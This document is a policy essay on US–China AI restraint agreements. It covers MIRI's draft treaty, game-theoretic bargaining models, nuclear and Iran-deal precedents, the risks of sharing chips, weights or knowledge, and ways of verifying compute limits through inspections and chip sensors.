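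An agreement with no exemption for safety research would prevent the work that might make it safe to lift the restrictions. But a researcher who studies how a very large model behaves also learns how to build one, and the country with the most laboratories can use an exemption most. An exemption can also make the limits unequal. If each side has a cap of 10 units and one side gets 5 more for safety or medical projects, the split becomes 60:40, the same as in the compounding example. The extra chips are harmless if they are used only for the approved work, but a side that breaks the agreement can put them to other uses.

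### The clauses of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues work on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI. They wrote a full draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it remains too dangerous, perhaps decades. They call the treaty's numbers best guesses. The table compares its main provisions with an unrestrained race.

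| Provision | Whom it strengthens compared with a race |
|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | China, if the United States expected to extend its lead |
| Further training of existing models, up to 10²³ FLOP | Whoever has the best models at signing |
| American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any run above 10²² FLOP | The United States and China, over every other state |
| Limits on research into better algorithms | Whoever expected to fall behind in research |
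| Either country can veto a change to the thresholds | Whoever gains if the thresholds stay where they are |
| Exceptions for uses such as safety tests, medicine and self-driving cars | Countries whose industries are ready to use them |

Scher and colleagues list among the costs that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". This is right if the alternative is a race the United States expects to win, and the training ban is then the clause it is most likely to refuse. The United States gives up less compared with its present position, because it keeps its existing models and the limits on research slow China's efforts to catch up in software. The draft also restricts the location and use of existing chips but does not require destroying them, so a country with more chips would still be ahead if the agreement collapsed.

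Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that a country could break out of the agreement too quickly. A state that can leave quickly and rebuild its lead also has a strong position in any renegotiation. If the parties destroyed their chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to start again. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version, without this destruction, to keep the benefits of existing AI. By the signing test, that version is also easier for the leader to sign, because destruction would take more from the leader than from the follower.

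The rule for changing thresholds is the weakest part of the draft. A technical body can propose changes, and in an emergency its director can impose one for thirty days. After that, the change needs the approval of an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and either can block it. Fearon conjectured that a split which satisfies both sides will last if neither can change it alone, but fixed thresholds become looser as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP at signing needs 10²² a little over four years later, and training below that level needs no approval. The Council would have to keep lowering the thresholds to maintain the same level of restraint, and the side that benefits from looser thresholds can refuse.

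The agreement depends heavily on its research limits, which are supposed to prevent this drift. Scher and colleagues say the limits are necessary for this reason, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research. This estimate counts only human researchers. After human-level AI, anyone with enough chips can run many AI researchers, and interviewing human experts no longer reveals most of the work. Scher and colleagues intend their agreement to stop progress before that point. A restraint agreement signed later could borrow many of the clauses, but it would have to limit running models as well as training them.

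The approvals clause is the worst one for other countries. A French or Indian laboratory wanting to train a model above 10²² FLOP would need written permission from both American and Chinese inspectors, and both governments would see its code and data. By the signing test, many countries would join anyway. A country with a 0.02 chance of winning a race can lose at most 0.02 by signing, and the draft offers security and access to AI infrastructure in return. A country with a serious AI programme has more to lose, and Scher and colleagues concede that the major powers will join only if it suits their interests. If Scher and colleagues are right about how long the next country needs to catch up, one holdout could break the agreement within a couple of years.

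The two leading states would also have to change their minds about the danger. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Some clauses in their proposed agreement would be acceptable to less worried governments. A government that puts the cost of having no deal at 0.05 could still accept a rule about reporting large training runs, because reporting hardly changes the odds, but it would refuse a ban on those runs if it was in the lead.

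### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

As of late November 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI, but not about limits of this kind. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations in the United States. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese government announced the same two steps but used the term AI.

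Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should have no illusions about their differences. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports these remarks and notes that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

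Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Trump said the same week that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

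These topics all have little effect on power. A warning about an escaped AI agent or an exchange of testing methods leaves both sides' odds almost unchanged, so it passes the signing test even if the savings are tiny. The choice of these topics fits the models, but governments also tend to start with easy subjects for ordinary diplomatic reasons. Even the incident channel needs work. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which to share.

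Meanwhile, the division of compute is changing without an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It now requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* on the news aggregator HeadTopics. China objected and threatened countermeasures. The United States still licenses sales of some older chips, such as Nvidia's H200, and Trump has suggested that the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once better ones have overtaken them.

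If these controls work, China's expected share of compute without a deal falls, so it would give up less by accepting a freeze. But the United States could then expect to pull further ahead without a freeze, which makes one less attractive to it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has an advantage in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both governments may expect to gain from continuing, and a freeze that looks fair to an outsider could fail the signing test on both sides.

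The two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so the same negotiators would have to split their time between any talks on compute and those on tariffs and chip sales.

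## Judging terms that share technology, money or access

A country that gives up its chance of catching up in AI will probably want something in return, such as money, chips or a share in the AI that others already have. Such a transfer can persuade the country to sign, but it can also strengthen that country so much that the other side refuses to make it.

The signing test can include the cost of a payment. Suppose each side would lose 0.15 of the prize in every period without a deal, and the leader pays the follower 0.05 per period on top of an even split of the savings. If the follower spends the payment on pensions, the leader's odds don't change, and it still gains 0.10 by signing. If the leader pays the same value in chips that lower its odds by 0.12, it loses 0.17 in total, more than the 0.15 it saves, so it refuses.

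### Five ways to pay

A payment strengthens the receiver only through what it can buy. A government can promise to spend the payment on hospitals, but that frees its hospital budget for weapons or data centres. Turning money into strength usually takes months or years, and longer if export controls stop the receiver from buying the best chips. The payer can stop future instalments but can't recover what the receiver has already spent.

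Chips work within weeks once a data centre with enough electricity is ready for them. If the leader holds 70% of the compute and gives the follower chips that make up 5% of the total, the leader's probability of winning falls by 0.03, 0.05 or 0.07, depending on whether the exponent in Fearon's power function is 0.5, 1 or 2. The leader can't get the chips back without the follower's consent. In a race, the shipment matters less each year as the world's stock of chips grows. At the 3.3-fold annual rate given earlier, a shipment equal to 5% of today's stock would be about 0.14% of the stock in three years. If an agreement freezes the stock, the same shipment stays at about 5% until the hardware wears out, so giving chips is riskier under a freeze than without one.

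The leader could instead keep the model on its own computers and let the receiver use it over the internet. Access can begin the same day. The leader can refuse requests about weapons or AI research, monitor how the receiver uses the service, and end access. But it can't take back answers it has already given, and the receiver may use them to train its own model, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Once AI reaches human level, unfiltered access would amount to lending the receiver a staff of researchers, so filtering requests matters more than limiting their number.

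Handing over the model's weights, the file of numbers it learns in training, goes much further. Whoever has the file can run the model on their own chips, retrain it for other purposes and remove its refusals. Copying the file takes hours, and nobody can recall a copy. The receiver still needs chips, which limit how many copies of the model it can run. In the earlier example of an equal cap, a six-month lead in software gave the leader 63% of the effective compute. If sharing the weights erased that lead, the leader's odds would fall by 0.13 with an exponent of 1, close to the largest fall it can accept, 0.15. This is a high estimate, because the receiver can't learn from the weights how to train the next model.

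Research knowledge includes training methods, better algorithms and the experience of people who have built large models. In the past it spread slowly because people had to learn it, but AI systems that do research might absorb a new method within days. Knowledge also makes every chip the receiver owns more productive, and the giver cannot take it back.

### What nuclear assistance did

The closest precedent for these terms is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and Article 4 guaranteed their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Peaceful and military nuclear technology overlap. Power reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for a bomb. A plant that enriches uranium to the few percent most reactors need can also enrich it to the roughly 90% needed for weapons.

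*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help under them were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

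In his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann estimates that each additional agreement raised a country's risk of starting a weapons program by 11%. Argentina had received 15 agreements by 1968 and 23 by 1978, when it started its program. Fuhrmann says this raised its risk by 88%, adding 11% for each of the eight extra agreements. But his type of statistical model compounds the increases, which gives about 130%. Security still mattered much more, since a country with a long-standing rival had almost ten times the risk of a similar country without one.

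The estimate is fairly uncertain. In several versions of the analysis, the link between agreements and new programs is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Fuhrmann also found that states seeking nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian technology, and that states that had legally renounced weapons were less likely to. A government that secretly wants a bomb has reason to sign many agreements, so part of the link may arise because states that already wanted weapons sought assistance. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that concern about the spread of weapons explains little of who received help. Suppliers mostly used it to strengthen allies and the enemies of their enemies, so many of these agreements were poor examples of exchanging technology for restraint.

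*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) is much more reassuring. It looks only at countries with power reactors and lists 28, including Japan, Sweden and Ukraine, that had built or started building one and never pursued a weapon between 1945 and 2009. The table shows Miller's figures for how often countries started weapons programs.

| Countries, 1954–2000 | Chance of starting a weapons program in a given year |
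|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |

The 0.51% comes from only about four programs. One of them, Iran's, began while work on the country's reactor had stopped. The 0.17% comes from a single program. When Miller accounts for wealth, industry and security, he finds no clear effect of energy programs in any of his nine statistical models, and in seven the estimated effect is a lower risk. With so few cases, he could have missed a moderate effect.

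Among countries that tried to build a bomb, four of the nine with an energy program succeeded, as did three of the eight without one. Counting North Korea as having had an energy program changes the success rates from 44% and 37.5% to 50% and 28.5%, so this comparison is fragile too.

One of Miller's two explanations for why reactors don't lead to more bombs is that they attract attention. In 60 declassified American assessments, intelligence agencies underestimated a country's weapons program 15% of the time if it had an energy program and 52% if it didn't. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of years if they had an energy program and 9% if they didn't. The declassified assessments may be an unrepresentative sample, but the differences are large.

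His other explanation is that reactors create dependence. Thirty-one countries ran nuclear power plants when Miller wrote, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type. In 1977, Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear program. Most of them said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear power would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons program around the same time, partly because the United States and Canada threatened its supply of reactors and fuel. Both countries also depended on the United States for their defence, so the fuel was only part of the pressure.

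Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they count different things. Fuhrmann's agreements include training and research, and more than twenty of the countries that signed nuclear power agreements never started building a power reactor. Scientists keep what they learn in training, whereas a reactor needs new fuel. Neither tested this difference directly, but it fits both sets of results.

The effects of training can last for decades. The Soviet Union began training North Korean nuclear scientists in the late 1950s, eventually more than 300 of them, and finished a research reactor in North Korea in 1965. North Korea built its own installation in the 1980s and tested a bomb in 2006. Force doesn't remove knowledge either. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq then acquired enrichment technology in secret and was probably only a few years from a basic weapon when the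 Gulf War of 1990–91 ended the effort. Civilian status gave limited protection from such attacks, since many of the targeted programs in Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* were peaceful and under international inspection.

A controlled AI service resembles imported fuel because the supplier can cut it off, whereas shared research knowledge, like the training of scientists, can't be taken back. The leverage from a service depends on a small number of suppliers acting together, as most makers of reactor fuel did by following common export rules. Openly released models weaken that leverage because a country that loses access to the service can run one of them instead.

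### The Iran deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. In return it received relief from sanctions, which mostly meant money and trade. The main limits had different end dates.

| Limit on Iran | Length |
|---|---|
| United Nations restrictions on arms sales | 5 years |
| United Nations restrictions on missile technology | 8 years |
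| No more than 5,060 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) enriching at its main site | 10 years |
| Enrichment only to 3.67%, and a stockpile of at most 300 kilograms | 15 years |

American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to enrich enough uranium for one bomb under the deal, up from two or three months before it.

Estimates of the money differed widely. Donald Trump said that Iran received $150 billion. Jack Lew, then Treasury Secretary, told Congress that Iran had a little over $100 billion abroad but could use only about half of it, because it owed or had already committed the rest. The governor of Iran's central bank put the amount released at $32 billion. Oil sales probably mattered more in the long run. If the deal let Iran export an extra million barrels a day at $50 each, Iran would earn about $18 billion more a year, and within three years the total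 would exceed the sum Lew described as usable.

Critics said the money would pay for missiles and for armed groups such as Hezbollah. Lew replied that Iran's government faced more than half a trillion dollars of urgent needs at home. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that Iran's military spending rose by 19% in 2017, which supports the critics, although Iran still spent far less than Saudi Arabia. Nobody can say how much of the rise the deal caused, since Iran could have moved money between budgets.

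The end dates were a more serious problem than the money. President Obama said in 2015 that by about year 13 of the deal, the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. The several-year version of Powell's test shows why governments could disagree about this. Suppose that Iran's odds in a conflict would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 after 13 years and that war would destroy a tenth of the prize. The deal then breaks down if Iran's later odds, discounted to the present, exceed its current odds by more than 0.11. For a government with a discount factor of 0.95, the gap is just under 0.11, so the deal barely holds. At 0.99 the gap is 0.33, and the government would rather fight now. These odds are invented, but the example shows that a government with a long horizon could reject a deal that a less patient ally accepted.

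Defenders of the deal reasonably answered that Iran was already two or three months from having enough material for a bomb without it. Events after the United States withdrew in May 2018 support them. Washington restored its sanctions and sharply cut Iran's oil income. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms at that level. That month Israel and the United States attacked the program, carrying out long-standing threats, as Harvard's Belfer Center notes.

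Both sides could therefore undo much of the deal, but not equally. The United States could stop Iran's future income but not recover what Iran had already spent, while Iran could install new centrifuges because it had kept its engineers. Restoring sanctions may also work less well in future. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* predicts that countries will find more ways around sanctions and that American financial dominance will erode.

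### When withholding provokes the weaker side

A leader might respond to the risk of payments by sharing nothing and slowing its rival's growth, but this can lead the weaker state to attack, as *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) explains.

In this model, the weaker state invests in production each period, and the stronger state controls resources or markets that the weaker one needs. After the weaker state has invested, the stronger one can use tariffs or sanctions to take part of the output. The weaker state will accept any deal that leaves it at least as much as it could expect from a war, which isn't much if it is weak. Expecting to lose part of its output, it invests less from the start. Economists call this a hold-up problem. It is also a commitment problem, because the stronger state can't credibly promise to take less.

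In the models so far, the size of the prize was fixed, so nothing was lost under peace. Here the weaker state produces less under peace than it would if it could keep all its output. Whoever wins a war can invest fully, so war becomes possible when the output lost under peace exceeds the losses from fighting.

Suppose that an investment of I produces 2√I. The best investment is 1, which produces 2 and leaves a surplus of 1. If the weaker state has an even chance of winning a war, it expects to keep half of what it produces, so it invests only 0.25. That produces 1 and leaves a surplus of 0.75. The waste under peace is therefore 0.25, and in general it is (1 − p)², where p is the weaker state's chance of winning. The last column uses the two-period version of the model with δ = 0.9.

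| Weaker state's chance of winning | Its investment | Surplus under peace | Waste | War breaks out if both sides' costs of fighting add up to less than this per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.23 |

Weakness therefore makes war more likely in this model, even though it makes victory less likely. It can also lead a rising state to attack, because waiting means more years of blocked growth. In Powell's models, only the declining side has a reason to fight rather than wait.

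Monteiro and Debs then let the weaker state's military strength depend on its economy, which gives the stronger state another reason to hold it back. If both states are patient, they can stay at peace without any waste only if holding the weaker state back would lower its chance of winning a war by a small enough amount. The limit on that drop is the two states' combined cost of fighting divided by the surplus. If that cost is a tenth of the surplus, the limit is ten percentage points.

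Monteiro and Debs's main case is Japan, whose economy grew from 15% of the size of America's in 1929 to 23% in 1940. Japan bought much of its oil from the United States. On 24 July 1941 it began to advance into Southeast Asia, and the next day the United States stopped selling it oil. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. The embargo made peace less attractive, but it was a response to a conquest. Japan's leaders had already decided on 2 July to move south even if that meant war with the United States, so the embargo can't be the whole explanation. Monteiro and Debs also say that the war had several causes.

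Germany, Monteiro and Debs's other case, fits less well. Hitler already wanted to conquer land in the east in 1928, and in April 1939 he rejected an American offer to discuss trade if he renounced further attacks. They argue that he had no assurance the United States would keep its markets open to a weaker Germany. That may be true, but its effect on his decisions is hard to separate from that of his wish for an empire.

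### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules have changed often. The government blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and agreed to allow it again that summer. As of late November 2026, the rules allow the H200 under licence but not the Blackwell chips.

This is a hold-up problem like the one in Monteiro and Debs's model. A Chinese company that builds its business on American chips could lose its supply after investing. China therefore has a reason to pay for its own chip industry, even if American chips would be cheaper and better. It also has a reason to give less weight to any American offer to sell more chips in return for restraint.

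The danger depends on how far the controls shift power. Suppose they hold China's share of the two countries' compute at 30% instead of 40%. China's odds then fall by about 5, 10 or 15 points for exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2. If a fully efficient peace allows a shift of at most ten points, the controls would rule it out at an exponent of 2 and would be just at the limit at an exponent of 1. If war would destroy half of the surplus, none of the three shifts would come close to the limit. Nobody has measured the real shares or the exponent, so the calculation can only show what the answer depends on.

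Monteiro and Debs expected economic ties between the United States and China to be a force for peace, because of nuclear weapons and the losses the United States would suffer by shutting a member of the World Trade Organization out of its markets. They wrote before the chip controls, and the second reason now looks weaker for advanced technology. China complained to the organisation in December 2022, but its appeals body hasn't been able to hear cases since 2019. The first reason still applies, since nuclear weapons make a war extremely destructive.

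China is also much less exposed than Japan was. It has a huge domestic market and its own chip makers, and it can retaliate because it processes most of the world's rare earths, whose export it restricted in 2025. But Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, and the less the controls let China buy from them, the less it would lose if a conflict over the island shut them down.

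The controls are more likely to lead China to refuse a restraint agreement than to attack. China would give up less by accepting a freeze because of the controls, but a freeze would also make its blocked position permanent. If China expects its own chips to catch up, or thinks the United States would keep pressuring it after signing, it may prefer to keep racing.

### Ranking the five payments

No study ranks these terms for AI, so the order below is a judgement based on the nuclear record and the Iran deal. It runs from the safest to the most dangerous for the side that shares.

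| Payment | Power it moves | How fast | What the payer can take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use of a model through a filtered service | Little, if the filter blocks weapons work and AI research | The same day | All future use, but not the results so far |
| 2. Money in instalments | Little to moderate, depending on what it can buy | Months to years | Future instalments |
| 3. Chips | Moderate, growing with the number of chips | Weeks once a data centre is ready | Nothing, though the chips wear out |
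| 4. Model weights | Large, up to the payer's whole software lead | Days | Nothing, though running them takes chips |
| 5. Research knowledge | Large, because it improves every later model | Years for people, perhaps days for AI researchers | Nothing |

The order by reversibility is more certain than the order by power shifted. Money would shift as much power as chips if the receiver could buy chips freely, and an unfiltered service could shift more than either. Weights and knowledge would swap ranks if the agreement really stopped all new training, because knowledge about training would then have little use, while the weights could still be run.

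The receiver has good reasons to prefer the opposite order. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of the country before the main sanctions relief arrived, and the United States ended that relief little more than two years later. A follower takes a similar risk if it limits its own chips in return for a service the leader can switch off, so it may ask for chips as part of the deal.

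## Judging inspection terms

A limit on compute or research is worth little unless each side can check that the other is keeping to it. But inspectors looking for banned work also see other things, some of which could help their government in a war or a race. An inspection clause can therefore shift power even when the limit itself binds both sides equally.

### Enough proof, but not too much

States spent 2.2% of world output on their militaries in 2016, although they could have saved money by agreeing to keep the same balance of power with fewer arms. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this fear can't fully explain the spending, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

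In one model, state A wants to stop state B from arming. In each period, A either offers B a share of the prize or does something costly, such as attacking or building weapons of its own. B decides whether to admit A's inspectors and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment may take several periods to succeed, and once it does, B can demand more. Inspectors make A more likely to catch the investment, but they may also learn things that improve A's chances in a conflict.

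A deal has to meet two conditions. Under what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, A must be likely enough to catch cheating that B doesn't try it. Under the security requirement, what A learns must not help it so much that it would rather start a conflict than keep the deal.

A simplified example shows how the two can be incompatible. Suppose a deal gives each side half of the prize in every period, while a conflict would give each of them 0.4. If B arms undetected, it can demand 0.8. If A catches it, they end up in conflict and B gets 0.4. B then gains by cheating unless A would catch at least three attempts in four. But A keeps the deal only while a conflict is worth no more than 0.5 to it, so the deal fails if inspections raise A's chance of winning from 0.5 to more than 0.6.

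Suppose that satellites and spies would catch 45% of attempts without B's help. If every further ten points of detection add two points to A's odds, a detection rate of 75% brings A's odds to 0.56 and the deal holds, as it would at any higher rate up to 95%. If they add ten points to A's odds instead, A reaches the limit of 0.6 at a detection rate of only 55%, and no amount of inspection satisfies both sides.

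Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed nothing useful except whether B was cheating. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of a violation at once and respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so signing could not leave it worse off. This is surprising for AI, where a common worry is that a cheater could gain a decisive lead within months. In the model, a fast breakout requires closer monitoring but doesn't by itself rule out a deal.

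The severity of the trade-off depends on what the agreement limits and which state the inspectors visit. Weapons that are small, quick to build or civilian-looking need more intrusive checks. Inspections are also riskier for a state if its other secrets are in the same buildings, or if its government hides a great deal from its own people.

### Iraq's inspectors and Saddam's bodyguards

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programs that no longer existed.

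Coe and Vaynman argue that the two conditions for a deal could not both be met. Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon before 1991 and still had the scientists. It had also hidden most of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Watching from outside was therefore not enough for the United States. In 2002 American intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded that Iraq was still pursuing these weapons, because they expected it to hide the evidence well.

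Close inspection was dangerous to Saddam because the United States was also trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They wanted to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programs, but it also protected Saddam. Most of the visits that Iraq obstructed involved these sites. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

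American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. A few people saw the problem at the time. In September 2002, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2002), a research institute in Washington, proposed inspections backed by military force. Under the proposal, the United States would promise not to seek regime change while the inspections were working, because the inspectors would otherwise be "nothing more than a Trojan horse for an invasion force".

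The best-known rival explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he might still have the weapons, but Coe and Vaynman cite later research that found no evidence for this and plenty against it. *Cheater's Dilemma*, an article in *International Security*, describes the Iraqi leadership's problem as how much to reveal after years of cheating. Keiger (2006) compares Iraq with Germany in the 1920s and blames incomplete defeat, quarrels among the victors and inspectors without independent intelligence. All of these could have been true alongside the danger to Saddam. The recordings and the pattern of blocked visits are strong evidence that the danger mattered, but they don't prove that Iraq would have opened up without it. Iraq also planned to restart its programs once the sanctions ended, so American suspicion of its intentions had some basis.

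### Battleships, bombers and missiles

In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and conscripts could return to uniform at any time, so limits on air forces or armies would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed its weakness, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". The government feared that if France learned of this weakness, it would stop relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

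During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded after satellites could count missile silos. The 1987 treaty that banned land-based intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because these missiles sat on trucks that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators settled on access to a single production site and a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. The inspection terms of the 2015 Iran deal were thorough at nuclear plants but left out the military bases, and Coe and Vaynman read them in the same way.

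The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the two sides had other reasons to arm, so the trade-off may not explain all of that spending. Officials who dislike an agreement also have a reason to exaggerate the risk of spying. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book, political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make an agreement possible. The contrast between ships and aircraft is the best evidence for the theory, because the same governments negotiated over both in the same years.

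### Too little inspection is dangerous too

Loose inspection can lead to war, even though a government might prefer it because close inspection can be unsafe and a loose regime offends nobody. The breakdown test covered shifts in power that happen whatever the two sides do, but a state decides for itself whether to build a weapon or train a forbidden model. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that preventive war over such a shift requires uncertainty about that decision, which loose inspection can leave in place. If A could see everything, it could threaten to attack as soon as B began, and B wouldn't begin because it would expect the attack.

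In the first example, A gets 0.5 if B is honest, 0.2 if B arms successfully, and 0.4 if A attacks now. A therefore prefers to attack if it thinks the chance of a secret program is above one in three, even though B may have no program, as Iraq didn't. A modest inspection that cut A's suspicion from 40% to 20% would prevent the war without proving whether B has a program.

Coe and Vaynman add that uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, because an innocent B could remove the uncertainty by opening up. B does so only if A can't exploit what it sees. Coe and Vaynman also disagree with Debs and Monteiro about whether inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no weapons. The American-led Iraq Survey Group did prove it after the invasion, at modest cost. But American troops occupied the country by then, so this shows only that enough access would have settled the question, and Saddam could hardly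 have granted that much.

This result fits AI research imperfectly. The threat of being caught can deter a government from starting a secret training run. But inspections can't deter the shift in power that comes when a researcher doing permitted work finds a much better algorithm, because nobody chooses when that happens.

### What an inspector of a data center could learn

| Information | Why the check needs it | How a rival could use it |
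|---|---|---|
| Location and layout | To find undeclared sites | To plan sabotage or an attack |
| Number and type of chips | To compare them with the cap | To judge who would win a race after a breakdown |
| Kind of work running | To tell training from the use of finished models | Little, unless it reveals what the researchers are working on |
| Training methods, code and data | To check limits on research | To make all of its own chips more productive |
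| Model weights | To test a model, or confirm that it is exempt | To run the model on its own chips |

The first two rows resemble the battleships. Satellites already show large data centers, so inspectors would mostly reveal the positions of power lines, cooling and guards. A chip count could hurt a government that is weaker than it pretends to be, as Britain was in the 1930s. The last two rows are much more dangerous because the information is the source of strength. A country that spies on a missile factory still has to build its own, but a country that steals a file of weights can use it immediately.

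The signing test shows how much risk of a leak a leader can accept. In the earlier example of an equal cap, the leader whose software improved tenfold a year lost 0.12 of its odds and could accept a loss of up to 0.15. If inspections let the follower copy the software, the leader would lose 0.38. So it can sign only if it thinks the chance of such a leak is below about 11%. The follower has less to lose from a leak but more to fear from inspectors who learn where its chips are, especially if it worries about an attack.

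Some terms require more of this information than others. Aarne and Petrie (2025) say in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that verifying a cap on a country's total data center compute would only require tracking chips through the supply chain. Verifying limits on research requires inspecting the methods themselves. So the terms that would do most to keep better software from eroding a cap are also the hardest to inspect safely.

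### Inspectors, sensors and special chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six ways to verify rules on the large-scale use of AI chips. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect cheats to get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

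Methods that rely on people have long precedents in arms control, and states could start using them soon. But they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Visits also expose more than other methods. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many verification methods need substantial access to data centers. They recommend building AI data centers away from other data centers and from sensitive military sites. Saddam's palaces show why that is sensible, but a model's weights still have to be in the building where it runs.

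Sensors could show what kind of work a chip is doing without anyone reading its files. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their software distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. When they tried to disguise training, the best method was to mix small updates to part of a model with ordinary use, which the software detected between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the brief dip in power during each update raised the detection rate to at least 98%. All the disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%.

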